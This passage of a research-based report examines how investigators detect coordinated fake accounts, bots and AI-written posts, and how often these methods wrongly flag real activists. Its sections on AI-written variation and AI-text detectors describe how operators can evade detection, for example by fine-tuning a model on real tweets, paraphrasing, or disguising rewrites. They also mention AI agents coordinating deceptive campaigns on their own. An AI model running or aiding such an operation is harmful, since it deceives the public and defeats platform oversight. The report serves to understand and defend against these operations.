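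Researchers often set the threshold as a percentage. Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 1 percent of ties in one test and the strongest 0.5 percent in two others. But a percentage threshold always keeps some ties, even when no one is coordinating, so applying it to ten thousand birdwatchers would still pick out those who post most alike.

Time windows in published studies range from one second to several weeks. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tried seven lengths, from ten seconds to a day, on 14 verified campaigns. Short windows identified tightly synchronized accounts. Long ones also revealed slower coordination but added noisier ties, since people who independently repost something popular will eventually do so on the same day. Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trade-off in *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* for investigators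 who combine several kinds of action. Accepting a match on any one action flags many accounts, while requiring a match on all of them leaves very few.

Even a well-tuned network does not separate fakes from activists. In tweets about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, Pacheco and colleagues found three clusters, totaling 315 accounts, that shared the same images. One cluster supported the protesters and two opposed them. In tweets from around the 2018 American midterm elections, the largest cluster on one day had 404 accounts, all calling for stricter gun laws through an app named Backfire Trump. The app tweeted at the president on its users' behalf whenever gun violence killed someone. The accounts were automated and coordinated, but they may well have belonged to 404 real people who had signed up.

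### How often strangers coincide

The usual argument for treating repeated, near-simultaneous sharing as evidence of coordination is that it is unlikely "unless a consistent coordination exists", a phrase quoted in *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021). The probability of such sharing without coordination depends on the size of the crowd.

Suppose 10,000 activists have never been in touch with each other. A campaign offers 100 links, and each activist shares five different ones, picked at random, at random moments in a single day. An investigator ties together any two accounts that share the same link within 60 seconds. The expected number of ties follows from three quantities:

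- The activists form 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs.
- Two activists have on average 5 × 5 / 100 = 0.25 links in common.
- Two random moments in a period of T seconds fall within 60 seconds of each other with probability 1 − (1 − 60/T)². For a day (86,400 seconds) this is 0.00139.

Multiplying the three gives about 17,000 coincidences, nearly all in different pairs. If everyone posts within one hour, the probability rises to 0.0331 and the total to about 413,000.

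Even the one-day figure makes the map useless. Each activist has ties to three or four strangers on average, and chains of these ties connect about 96 percent of the 10,000 activists into one cluster.

Requiring two coincidences helps a great deal. One person's five links form 10 of the 4,950 possible link pairs, so two activists share 10 × 10 / 4,950 = 0.0202 link pairs on average. Both links must also coincide in time, so the investigator multiplies by the square of the probability above. That leaves about 2 pairs of activists over a day and about 1,100 over an hour. A common shortcut, the Poisson formula, gives 3 and 1,700 because it ignores that two people who have matched on one link have only four left each to match on. The 1,100 pairs still involve close to 2,000 people, a fifth of the movement.

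All of this assumes that every link is equally popular, that people post at random times, and that activists make their choices independently of each other and of any common prompt. A real rally breaks all of these assumptions. Speakers say something quotable and everyone posts it at once, or the organizers email a link and supporters click on it straight away. Suppose the organizers send five links during the day, and every activist shares each link at a random moment in the ten minutes after it arrives. Every pair of activists then has all five links in common, and their shares of any given link coincide with probability 0.19.

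| How the activists post | Pairs with at least one coincidence | Pairs with at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Random links, over one day | 17,000 | 2 |
| Random links, over one hour | 412,000 | 1,100 |
| Five emailed links, ten minutes for each | 33 million | 12 million |

A rule that wrongly linked two pairs of people on a quiet day now links a quarter of all possible pairs, even though all of these people are real.

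### Null models and matched activists

A null model is an exact description of how accounts would behave if nobody were coordinating them. The random activists are a poor null model. With real data, researchers often run a permutation test. They keep some features of the data, shuffle the rest many times, and count how often the shuffled data look as coordinated as the real data. The share that do is roughly the p-value. Pacheco and colleagues recommended shuffling which accounts shared which items before drawing any ties between accounts.

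The result depends on which posting patterns the shuffle preserves. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) compares four null models. Two spread each account's actions evenly, one across the whole period of the data and the other across the period when that account was active, so both mistake daily routines and breaking news for coordination. The third keeps each account's usual posting hours, so two night-shift nurses don't look coordinated for posting at 4 a.m. The fourth draws posting times from the moments when everyone else shared the same item, so it treats a rush to a viral post as chance. It is the least likely of the four to wrongly flag a rally crowd, but it can also miss a genuine operation. None of the four allows for both personal habits and viral posts.

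Posting patterns that chance can't explain can come from many kinds of coordination. *Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) studied accounts on X that repeatedly undid and redid the same repost. It counted two accounts as coordinated only if they acted within 60 seconds of each other at least twice, and significantly more often than independent accounts would. Most of the organized reposting in the study promoted Chinese-script content, which appears to have been mainly commercial spam.

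Researchers can also compare suspects with real people who discussed the same subject at the same time. This comparison matters in a dispute about whether governments run joint campaigns. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, mapped interactions among accounts that Twitter had linked to different states and reported strategic collaboration, but they had assumed that any interaction between two such accounts was coordinated. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, added control accounts that had used the same hashtags in the same period. They ran 197 comparisons and found no statistically significant coordination between any pair of states. The accounts of Qatar's operation and those of a joint Egyptian and Emirati one had looked suspiciously close, but a difference at least as large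 as the one observed would arise by chance nearly half the time.

When the control group is made up of people interested in a topic, most of them have not organized anything. To avoid mistaking a real movement for a coordinated fake, an investigator needs to compare suspect accounts with those of organized activists, who use scripts, schedules and group chats to coordinate.

Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) came closer than most to separating coordinated fakes from organized activists in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*. They analyzed 33 large campaigns, nearly all of which Twitter had exposed. They linked two accounts if both posted an identical message within a minute of each other, or if both retweeted the same message within a minute of each other on at least ten occasions. On average, this caught 74 percent of a campaign's accounts. For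 a few campaigns, they also built control groups from users in the same country who posted about as much and, in the stricter version, used the same hashtags. In the Russian campaign aimed at Americans, the method caught more than 80 percent of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of the controls. That rate is low, but among 10,000 activists it would still mean wrongly flagging about 100 people.

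They also tested a genuine movement, in which Germans posted personal messages under the hashtag #allesindenArm to encourage vaccination against Covid-19. Its members coordinated no more than randomly chosen users. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because participants wrote their own messages. Members of a union that gives them a text to post at noon would probably look more coordinated.

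Schoch and colleagues attribute the difference between astroturfing and activism to the difficulty of supervising paid staff. The person running a campaign wants convincing personas, but the staff want to finish quickly, so they copy and paste when unsupervised. They also tend to post during office hours and take weekends off. A charity's press officer does too, so this pattern is weak evidence of astroturfing, as Schoch and colleagues recognize.

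*Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* (Gabriel, Broniatowski and Johnson, 2023) found that the Chinese and Iranian campaigns Twitter exposed in 2019 showed little or no unusual link sharing at short intervals, though later campaigns from both countries did. A test based on synchronized links would have missed the earlier campaigns.

Other researchers measure synchronization without presuming that it is suspicious. *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media* (Magelinski, Ng and Carley, 2021) defines a synchronized action as two users doing the same thing at the same time, measured with a sliding five-minute window. It builds a separate view of the network for each type of action, such as hashtags or mentions. *A combined synchronization index for grassroots activism on social media* (Ng and Carley, 2022) proposes an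 index designed for activists. A good organizer hopes for a high score on a measure like this, so the score can't count against a movement by itself.

### The limits of detection

Iannucci and colleagues worked out mathematically how small or careful an operation can be before nobody can find it in posting data. They convert the p-value for each pair of accounts into a score, −ln(p) − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts. Pairs inside an operation average a higher value, μ, which is the strength of the signal. Detection then depends on μ, the number of accounts in the data (n), and the number in the operation (k).

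For a small operation, the result has three regions:

- If μ is below about √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)), detection is "impossible". For any test, however clever, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least 34 percent.
- If μ is above √n / (k − 1), detection is "easy", because a fast standard test will work.
- In between, detection is "hard". The fast tests they analyzed fail, and checking every possible group would take too long.

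With 30 fake accounts among 10,000, the two boundaries are about 0.63 and 3.4, which correspond to p-values of about 0.2 and 0.01 for a typical pair of fakes. The operation is undetectable if the typical p-value is about 0.2 or above, and easy to detect if it is about 0.01 or below. For comparison, a typical independent pair has a p-value of 0.37, using the geometric mean. An exhaustive search for the 30 fakes would have to examine an 88-digit number of groups. Large operations are much easier to detect. With 300 fakes, easy detection needs a typical p-value of only about 0.31, because nearly 45,000 pairs all deviate slightly in the same direction.

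Combining several kinds of action helps in theory. If an operation leaves equally strong, independent signals in M kinds of action, every boundary falls by a factor of √M, so four kinds halve it. The improvement was smaller for real operations, partly because different members took part in different actions. The proofs assume that pairs are independent and that the operation is one uniform group, so the boundaries are approximate for real data.

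Iannucci and colleagues then tested the theory on 26 known operations and seven kinds of action. Detection was easy in 84 percent of these cases under the null model that classifies the most activity as suspicious, but in only 36 percent under the one that allows for viral posts. Much of the behavior that makes operations look detectable could therefore also come from a crowd reacting to the same post.

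Tight clusters turn up almost everywhere, which is the researchers' most important finding for anyone accused on the basis of a network map. Even a cluster far too dense to be an accident may consist mainly of ordinary people. Under the null model that keeps each account's usual hours, 51 cases fell in the impossible region. Software that searched for the densest group found a significantly dense one in 47 of them, but the group matched the real operation better than chance in only 15. When the researchers pooled all seven kinds of action, only 4 to 22 percent of the accounts in a typical flagged group belonged to the operation, depending on the null model. Most of the others were controls.

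Surprisingly, the crudest null models were the best at recovering the known operations. Iannucci and colleagues suspect this is because Twitter caught mostly careless operators, who made no effort to post at the hours a person would, and missed the careful ones. Success rates on old takedowns, including Schoch's 74 percent, may therefore overstate how well these methods would work on the next operation. Schoch and colleagues also worry that Twitter may have used similar methods to find the campaigns, so they included a South Korean secret service campaign whose account names came from agents' laptops.

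### Coordinated groups in the Israel-Hamas war

Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, applied the standard method to 4.5 million tweets, most of them from the first ten weeks of the war in 2023. They kept only the strongest 1 in 100,000 ties, which left 11 groups of six or more accounts, 541 accounts in all. They then read what the groups had posted, which many studies of coordination never do.

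They also checked the 191 posts that at least five members of the same group had retweeted, and classed 12 of them as misleading.

| What the group mainly did | Misleading posts | How the researchers read it |
|---|---|---|
| Retweeted accounts of Iran's supreme leader | 6 | Suspicious |
| Copied a Quaker lobby's call for a ceasefire | 0 | Consistent with open organizing |
| Retweeted an anonymous Indonesian war-news account | 1 | Suspicious |
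| Retweeted accounts of the Ahmadiyya Muslim community | 0 | Consistent with open organizing |
| Retweeted critics of Iran's government | 0 | Not classified |
| Retweeted Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist organization | 0 | Suspicious |
| Retweeted greetings from a Pakistani Islamic organization | 0 | Consistent with open organizing |
| Retweeted an Indian fact-checking organization | 5 | Suspicious |
| Copied an appeal for satellite internet in Gaza | 0 | Consistent with open organizing |
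| Copied a claim about the Gaza hospital explosion | 0 | Not classified |
| Retweeted American right-wing commentators | 0 | Not classified |

Elmas and colleagues conclude that most of the coordination was advocacy, solidarity or humanitarian organizing, and that treating coordination as a sign of harm would misclassify most of the groups. Their own sorting is more cautious, with four groups on each side and three in doubt. But even if all the doubtful groups were hostile, a platform that removed all 11 would have silenced a Quaker peace appeal and a religious community.

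Four groups looked suspicious because they concentrated their retweets on a few accounts, posted almost nothing original, and copied templates. The group around the Indian fact-checkers also mixed genuine corrections with a false claim that Al Jazeera had staged footage of dead bodies. The more innocent-looking groups linked openly to identified organizations or campaigns, and the accounts they promoted got most of their retweets from outside the group.

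These features don't separate the groups well. Retweets made up at least 95 percent of activity in eight of the 11 groups, so a lack of original posts was normal. Only the Quaker, satellite and hospital groups relied on copied text, and the researchers classed two of those three as innocent. The suspicious groups also didn't supply most of the retweets of the accounts they promoted. Their share was 29 percent for the fact-checkers, 21 percent for one Hizb ut-Tahrir account and 6 percent for the Indonesian news account.

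The Quaker case is especially hard to classify. The accounts posted one identical text, wrote almost nothing else and retweeted heavily, so Elmas and colleagues suggested that someone may have used a network of retweet bots. Yet the Quaker lobby had openly launched the campaign on its own website. Supporters who rarely tweet but were willing to post a ready-made message would produce much the same data. The researchers say only account-level evidence could settle such questions.

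Reading the posts did show which groups were spreading misleading material. The 12 misleading posts came from only three groups, and Elmas and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether group size alone could explain this. They assigned the "misleading" label to 12 random posts, 100,000 times, and the labels fell in three or fewer groups in 3.9 percent of the trials. This result somewhat overstates the evidence, because the test treats each post as separate, while the 12 posts repeat only three claims and so were always likely to bunch together. The table also leaves out copied posts that few members retweeted, which is why the hospital group has a zero despite spreading a contested claim.

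Toxic language was not a reliable sign of misleading posts. The Hizb ut-Tahrir group had the most toxic language and no misleading posts, while the group promoting the fact-checkers was less toxic than ordinary users and had five misleading posts. With only 11 groups, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but these two cases show that a filter for abusive language would have picked the wrong group.

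### What AI-written variation changes

Schoch's method works because bored employees copy and paste. A language model removes that temptation because it can produce forty different posts with no more work from the employee than one. If every post is worded differently, a test for identical tweets posted within a minute of each other won't detect them. Tests based on retweets still work, because a retweet can't be paraphrased, but an operator can program the accounts to retweet hours apart.

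In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues expected a campaign that paraphrased its posts to keep its hashtags, so they looked for accounts that used the same sequence of at least five hashtags in a day. This method fails if the operator has the model generate the hashtags too.

Software that compares meaning instead of wording can again mistake sincere agreement for coordination. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) uses a score that rises with similar meaning, bursts of posting and repeated rhetoric, and falls with varied vocabulary. During news about Donald Trump's diplomacy over Ukraine, "wartranslated", an English-language channel that translates material about the war, scored highest on Telegram, mainly because it posted in a burst when there was something to report. Rybar, a well-known pro-Kremlin military channel, consistently scored near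 the bottom, partly because its vocabulary was varied. A language model can vary its vocabulary on request, so an AI-run operation would probably also score low.

AI also complicates the idea of common direction. Di Marco and colleagues cite evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. An operator might give fifty agents a goal and let them work out who amplifies whom. The posting data would then look more like a movement's, with imitation spreading from account to account, even though one person had started all fifty.

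### What video platforms change

A tweet is mostly text, but a TikTok video combines pictures, speech, music, a caption and hashtags, and users often rework each other's videos. *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms* (Wohlert, Vega and colleagues, 2025) built a separate network for each element from 24,463 posts about the 2024 European election in Germany. The networks showed different groups of accounts, so an investigator who looked only at captions would miss some of the groups.

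Exact matching misses copies of a video that people have cropped, added text to or recorded themselves beside. Looser matching catches those copies but also catches critics, since some users alter a video to show that they disagree with it. Matching by music is also risky, because thousands of people may use a trending song in videos about unrelated subjects, and a network based on music links them all.

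Strict matching reduces such errors but misses many copies. For still images in the Israel-Hamas study, Elmas and colleagues chose a cutoff at which 98 percent of matches were correct. That cutoff found only about half of the copies and near-copies in their test sample.

Wohlert and colleagues found accounts with similarly constructed usernames that were active only around the election. That deserves a closer look, though a party's youth wing might open a batch of accounts for the campaign and forget them afterwards.

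### Signs of central direction that remain

Organized activists also coordinate their posts, so the most useful signs of fakes are things committed activists would have little reason to do, such as trading usernames or raising money for the opposition. Pacheco and colleagues found accounts passing usernames among themselves. In March 2017, 23 accounts took the name @GullyMN49 within five days, perhaps to keep a notorious persona going after complaints. In another cluster, six accounts shared seven names, including both @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and seemed to be raising money from both sides.

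Supporting both sides of a conflict is strong evidence that a network of accounts is a coordinated fake, even when the accounts keep the same names. In the Russian campaign aimed at Americans, Schoch and colleagues found that accounts posing as Black Lives Matter activists and accounts posing as Trump supporters belonged to one network, linked by simultaneous posts and retweets. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, whose work Elmas and colleagues cite, found more than 25 accounts that copied the same disinformation during the Israel-Hamas war and switched between the two sides. AI can vary the wording of such posts, but the accounts still have to support the causes their operator was hired to support.

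Shared schedules are a weaker sign. Schoch and colleagues saw groups of accounts in every campaign they studied become busy or fall silent at about the same time. Members of a real movement also do this around a march or a court ruling. If the accounts claim to have nothing in common and no event explains the timing, a single manager running them becomes a better explanation.

The software used to post can also help. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) adds the posting app to five standard indicators, including shared links and hashtags. A shared app can connect accounts that never post at the same time, but popular apps have to count for very little, or they would link many unrelated accounts. Forty supposedly unconnected accounts that all use the same obscure scheduling tool are worth investigating, but they may belong to forty nurses whose union recommended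 the tool in its newsletter.

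## Bot detectors and AI-text detectors: how they work and how often they err

A bot detector scores one account at a time for signs of automation, and an AI-text detector scores a single piece of writing, whereas coordination methods compare accounts with each other. Both detectors are quick and inexpensive, so an investigator can run them on every account that uses a protest's hashtag. At that scale, even a small error rate can put thousands of real people under suspicion.

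### How a bot detector works

Developers train most bot detectors on accounts that someone has labeled "bot" or "human." They compute features for each account, such as its age, posting hours and the number of people it follows. Software then finds the combinations of features that best separate the two groups. A new account gets a high score if it resembles the labeled bots.

The best-known detector is Botometer, which Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media has run since 2014. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, describes how it worked. A user entered the name of a Twitter account, and the service fetched the account's recent posts and contacts, computed about a thousand features and returned a score from 0 to 1. Botometer had no official cutoff, so users had to decide what score indicated a bot.

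By 2019 the training data contained 57,155 accounts labeled as bots and 30,853 labeled as human. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, doubt many of those labels. The largest group of "bots" was spam and promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010, and the researchers who collected them had never claimed they were automated. Other accounts were labeled as bots for joining "follow trains", in which human activists follow each other to build an audience quickly. A detector trained on such examples may learn to treat a common organizing habit as a sign of automation.

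### The dispute over Botometer

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify. They collected scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. The accounts were 1,018 American and German national politicians, 955 mostly self-declared bots, and 2,161 accounts that Botometer's developers had labeled.

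Overall, a randomly chosen bot scored higher than a randomly chosen human 85 percent of the time. But researchers who count bots need a cutoff, so Rauchfleisch and Kaiser applied one of 0.76, which an earlier study had used. They also adjusted the mix of accounts so that 15 percent were bots, a common estimate for Twitter at the time. Under these conditions, only 59 percent of the flagged accounts were bots, and about 80 percent of the bots were missed. When the humans were all German politicians, only 24 percent of the flagged accounts were bots.

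These figures imply that Botometer wrongly flagged only about 2.5 percent of the humans in the full set and 5.6 percent of the German politicians. Because humans far outnumbered bots, these errors still made up a large share of the flags.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 flagged politicians by hand and found some automation in one account, whose owner had set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter as well. Most of the others had been inactive. Scores also changed enough over the three months that 7.4 percent of the German politicians and 27.2 percent of the main group of bots were above the cutoff on some days and below it on others.

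Gallwitz and Kreil, who examined research that relied on these scores, report that Botometer classed 47 percent of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots in April 2018, at a cutoff of 0.5. A year later the figure was 0.4 percent, possibly because the developers had added the members to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the change would not have made Botometer more accurate for other accounts.

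Gallwitz and Kreil also repeated a study by Keller and Klinger, who had reported that 9.9 percent of the followers of German political parties were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. With the same cutoff, they got 51.8 percent in 2019. They then inspected 109 of the flagged accounts, taken at regular intervals from the list, and found no bots. More than a fifth had posted only one tweet, which was enough for a score near the maximum.

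Another team that had studied bots in vaccine discussions shared its list of 197,971 flagged accounts, and Gallwitz and Kreil inspected 121 of them. They found no automation in 116, whose owners included a pediatric nurse practitioner in New York and a medical student in Rwanda. The other five used harmless automation, such as a feed of research jobs. At least two people were labeled "vaccine bots" after retweeting an appeal for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever, because the appeal mentioned vaccinations.

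Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that counting bots this way is circular, because the right cutoff depends on how common bots are, which is what researchers want to find out. Even the 15 percent estimate for Twitter came from an earlier version of Botometer.

*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include two of Botometer's developers, replies that the critics tested the tool unfairly. It argues that Botometer counts partly automated accounts as bots, while Gallwitz and Kreil were looking for deceptive political ones, and that public figures' accounts are poor stand-ins for those of ordinary users because staff often run them. It also says the critics changed their labeling criteria during the study and condemned a whole field on the evidence of one tool. The paper accepts that detectors trained on old bots can fail on new ones,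 and it recommends checking a sample of results by hand.

The point about definitions is fair, but it can't explain 116 accounts with no automation at all. The party followers and vaccine tweeters weren't chosen for being famous, either. Gallwitz and Kreil went too far in the other direction when they wrote that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. Linvill and Warren later found a clear example in 686 AI-run accounts that posed as American conservatives on X.

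The dispute is now mostly historical. Elmas counted more than a million Botometer checks by members of the public between 2020 and 2023, mainly of established accounts that posted often. In the summer of 2023 Twitter restricted access to its data, and use of Botometer fell from about 520 checks a day in June to zero by early July. It returned in 2024 as Botometer X. According to the developers' notice for OSoMe's *botometer* software, this version is an archive of scores based on data from before June 2023, so it can't contain a score for an account opened since. Users can calculate new scores if they supply the account data themselves, according to Indiana University's catalog entry for *Botometer Pro Api*, but people outside the platform seldom have those data.

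### Newer bot detectors

Language models make the text of posts less useful for finding bots, so some researchers rely on an account's history instead. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared the two approaches on 2,432 old Twitter accounts. A detector that used only history and profile features rated a random bot as more likely to be a bot than a random human 97.7 percent of the time, against 83.0 percent for one that used only text. When Katyal altered the bots' tweets to have as many links, hashtags and mentions as human ones, the text detector got worse and the history detector was unaffected.

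But the humans in this collection were unusually well established. Their accounts were on average about 1,000 days older than the bots', and 46 percent had Twitter's verified badge, compared with 1 percent of the bots. Cresci and colleagues had already warned against relying on the badge, because researchers sometimes use it to choose which accounts to count as human. Someone who opens an account to join a protest has no history, few followers and no badge, so this kind of detector could easily mistake a movement's newest members for bots.

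*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an account's behavior varies over time. The software turns the account's history into a string of symbols for posts, replies, retweets and long pauses, and records what each post contained in a second string. It then cuts the strings into segments and summarizes the differences between segments in 20 numbers. In the paper's data, people's behavior usually varied moderately. Some bots hardly varied, while others changed abruptly, perhaps because their owners had given them a new purpose.

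The results are F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of fakes caught. A perfect detector would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.5 in these tests.

| Test | Accounts | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Bots of many kinds | 32,056 bots, 42,773 humans | 0.86 |
| AI-driven network | 1,140 bots, 1,140 humans | 0.94 |
| 32 influence campaigns | Equal numbers of campaign accounts and controls | 0.88 on average |

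Botometer scored 0.92 on the first test. The bots in the second test used ChatGPT to write posts, some of which promoted cryptocurrency scams. These bots were easy to find because they amplified each other, and a simple search for shared retweets scored 0.99.

The third test is closest to the problem of separating fake accounts from a real movement, because the control accounts had discussed similar subjects at the same time. Scores ranged from 0.71 for Qatar's campaign to 1.00 for two others. Ariyarathne and colleagues plotted how the accounts' mix of posts, replies and retweets changed over time for one Venezuelan and one Ugandan campaign, and the fake and control accounts looked much alike. They point out that some campaigns employ real people, whose accounts naturally show human habits. The full method, which also uses changes in content, still scored 0.87 on each of these two campaigns.

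An actual investigation would be harder than this test. To classify each account, the software used the correct labels of all the other accounts, including the rest of the same campaign. The result therefore shows how well the method finds one more member of a network that investigators have already mostly identified. Even with that help, it misclassified about one account in eight. The test also had as many fake accounts as real people, which would be very unusual in a movement.

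### How AI-text detectors work

Statistical detectors run a text through a language model and measure how predictable each word is, given the words before it. Language models tend to choose likely words, so the detectors treat very predictable text as evidence of AI. They can therefore misclassify people who write in simple or conventional phrases, because that writing is also predictable.

Trained classifiers learn from labeled samples of human and AI writing, and can pick up any difference between them, even an irrelevant one. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, trained one on Kazakh texts and found that it wrongly flagged 7.6 percent of human passages as AI-written. When Ozaman cut human passages to their first 50 words, the error rate rose to 24.4 percent. The AI samples in the training data had been shorter than the human ones, so the classifier had partly learned to treat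 short texts as AI-written.

A watermark is a signal that an AI company deliberately adds to its model's text. The company's software uses a secret key to favor certain words, and anyone with the key can later test whether those words appear more often than chance would predict. A short post has too few words for a reliable test, and paraphrasing weakens the signal. Operators can also choose a model that adds no watermark.

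### Error rates for different kinds of writing

The best commercial detectors now do very well on long English texts. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram flagged all of 200 AI texts and none of 200 human ones. But *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that detectors missed some fully AI-generated texts and flagged some mostly human-written ones on a benchmark that records how much of each document is AI-written.

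Free detectors can be far worse. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes an audit of four detectors on 1,992 everyday texts. The open detectors mistook up to 78 percent of human writing for AI, and only one commercial system could still find AI text when the auditors limited false positives to 0.5 percent. The same paper cites a study in which five people who used language models every day made one mistake in 300 articles, so experienced readers can do much better than the near-chance results usually reported for the public.

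Social media posts are harder to classify because they are short. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tested detectors on an even mix of human and AI tweets about 11 controversial topics. GPTZero was 94.5 percent accurate when GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote the AI tweets from a short description. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 2,000 real tweets, GPTZero's accuracy fell to 49 percent, no better than chance, and human readers scored 54 percent. Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 for each model in the study, which any operator could afford. Newer models are unlikely to be worse at imitating tweets.

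Many campaigners write their own text and have AI tidy it up. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts of academic papers. Neither flagged any originals from 2013 to 2015. After an AI model had lightly edited abstracts from that period and from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent and GPTZero 38 to 49 percent. But when the researchers used software to disguise AI rewrites, the detectors flagged fewer than 4 percent. A volunteer who has a chatbot fix their grammar is thus more likely to be flagged than an operator who runs AI-written text through such software.

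A detector's error rate also depends on which labels users count as AI-written. Some detectors have a "mixed" label for text that is partly AI-written. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero very rarely gives human essays its plain "AI" label, but its error rate rises about tenfold if users also count "mixed" and low-confidence results.

The best-known complaint about these tools, that they penalize people writing in a second language, comes from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) summarizes. They ran seven detectors on English-test essays by Chinese students, and one detector flagged nearly 98 percent, though the detectors rarely flagged native speakers. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, later reported that its own tool had a significant gap between native and second-language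 writers only for texts of under 300 words, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts. Nearly all posts are shorter than that, so this finding offers little reassurance to the people who write them.

Current detectors differ enormously in how often they mistake human writing for AI text. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. Four detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of the manuscripts, and six flagged more than 88 percent. Corrections by native-speaking editors raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25 to 32 percent and cut another's from 17 to 8 percent. Not all detectors are biased against non-native writers, but an investigator who picks a free tool without testing it may well get one that is.

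Some AI-text detectors are now more likely to wrongly flag formal human writing than informal writing. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) set eight detectors so that each wrongly flagged 5 percent of informal human writing. At that setting, the four strongest flagged between 71 and 98 percent of a set of formal essays by native speakers, while the other four flagged 2 to 12 percent. Writing in dialect or by non-native speakers was among the least likely to be flagged. Depending on the detector, a movement's carefully worded press release could be more likely to be wrongly flagged than posts its members write in slang.

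Detectors trained on English can fail in other languages. Ozaman tested five popular detectors on 1,530 Kazakh passages written before ChatGPT. One flagged 81.4 percent of them as AI-written, while another flagged none but also missed all the AI text. Neither GPTZero nor Pangram lists Kazakh among the languages it supports.

There is little evidence on translated posts. Ozaman places machine translation in a "gray zone" because software chose the words but a person may have written the original. An emigrant who translates a post for friends and an operator who translates propaganda may produce equally artificial text.

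### What a correct "AI-written" result proves

Even a correct result supports only claim 5, the use of AI, because it concerns the text and not the person who posted it. It does not show that the account is a bot, since a person can copy text from a chatbot and post it by hand.

AI use is also too common to single out an operation. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that 32.8 percent of English-only web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. If ordinary people used AI in a third of their posts, and a campaign used it in all of its posts, a campaign post would be only three times as likely to be AI-written as an ordinary one. Dawkins and colleagues recommend treating AI detection as one piece of evidence alongside information about the account and its network.

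### Language models as labelers

An investigator can also give posts or profiles to a general-purpose language model and ask whether they belong to an influence operation. Very little published evidence shows how accurate the answers are. Tests on famous old campaigns could be misleading, because the model's training data may have included accounts of them.

A model given only the text of a post has to classify it by topic, opinion and style, all of which an operation can share with the movement it copies. The model may therefore label unpopular opinions as foreign.

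Research on related methods suggests that this risk is real. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested software on Telegram that compares the meaning of posts, and it wrongly flagged channels with some political perspectives more often than others. The software looks for coordination rather than judging single posts, so this result is only indirect evidence about labeling. Evidence on dialect bias is also indirect and comes mainly from AI-text detectors, whose biases vary by tool.

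A labeler that relied on opinion could mistake many real people for participants in a coordinated campaign. *It is not all automated and false* (Kermani, Mahdi Soltani and colleagues, 2026) examined popular Persian tweets from the 2022 protests over the death of Mahsa Amini. Five human coders identified 1,388 accounts that supported the regime and judged that 84 percent of them were probably not part of a coordinated campaign. By their judgment, a model that labeled every pro-regime account as part of an operation would have been wrong about most of them. The coders could have missed well-hidden accounts, and the study covered only accounts whose tweets got more than 1,000 likes.

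### Why small error rates produce mostly false accusations

Suppose 100,000 accounts are posting about a protest and 200 of them belong to an operation. A detector catches 90 percent of the operation's accounts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest.

- It catches 0.90 × 200 = 180 fakes.
- It wrongly flags 0.02 × 99,800 = 1,996 real people.
- Its precision is 180 / (180 + 1,996) = 8.3 percent.

More than nine in ten of the flagged accounts therefore belong to real people. Even if the detector caught all 200 fakes, only 9.1 percent of the accounts it flagged would be fake, because it would still wrongly flag just as many of the other 99,800 accounts.

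If *b* is the base rate, *r* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). In the next table, the catch rate stays at 90 percent while the base rate and false-positive rate vary.

| Fakes among 100,000 accounts | Precision if *f* = 12% | *f* = 2% | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 15% | 64% |
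| 200 | 1.5% | 8.3% | 64% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 13% | 48% | 95% | 99% |
| 20,000 | 65% | 92% | 99.6% | More than 99.9% |

The 12 percent column roughly matches the behavior-change method if its errors in the campaign test fell equally on fakes and controls. No bot detector described here comes close to the 0.01 percent rate in the last column. With 200 fakes, a detector needs a false-positive rate below about 0.18 percent for at least half of its flags to be correct.

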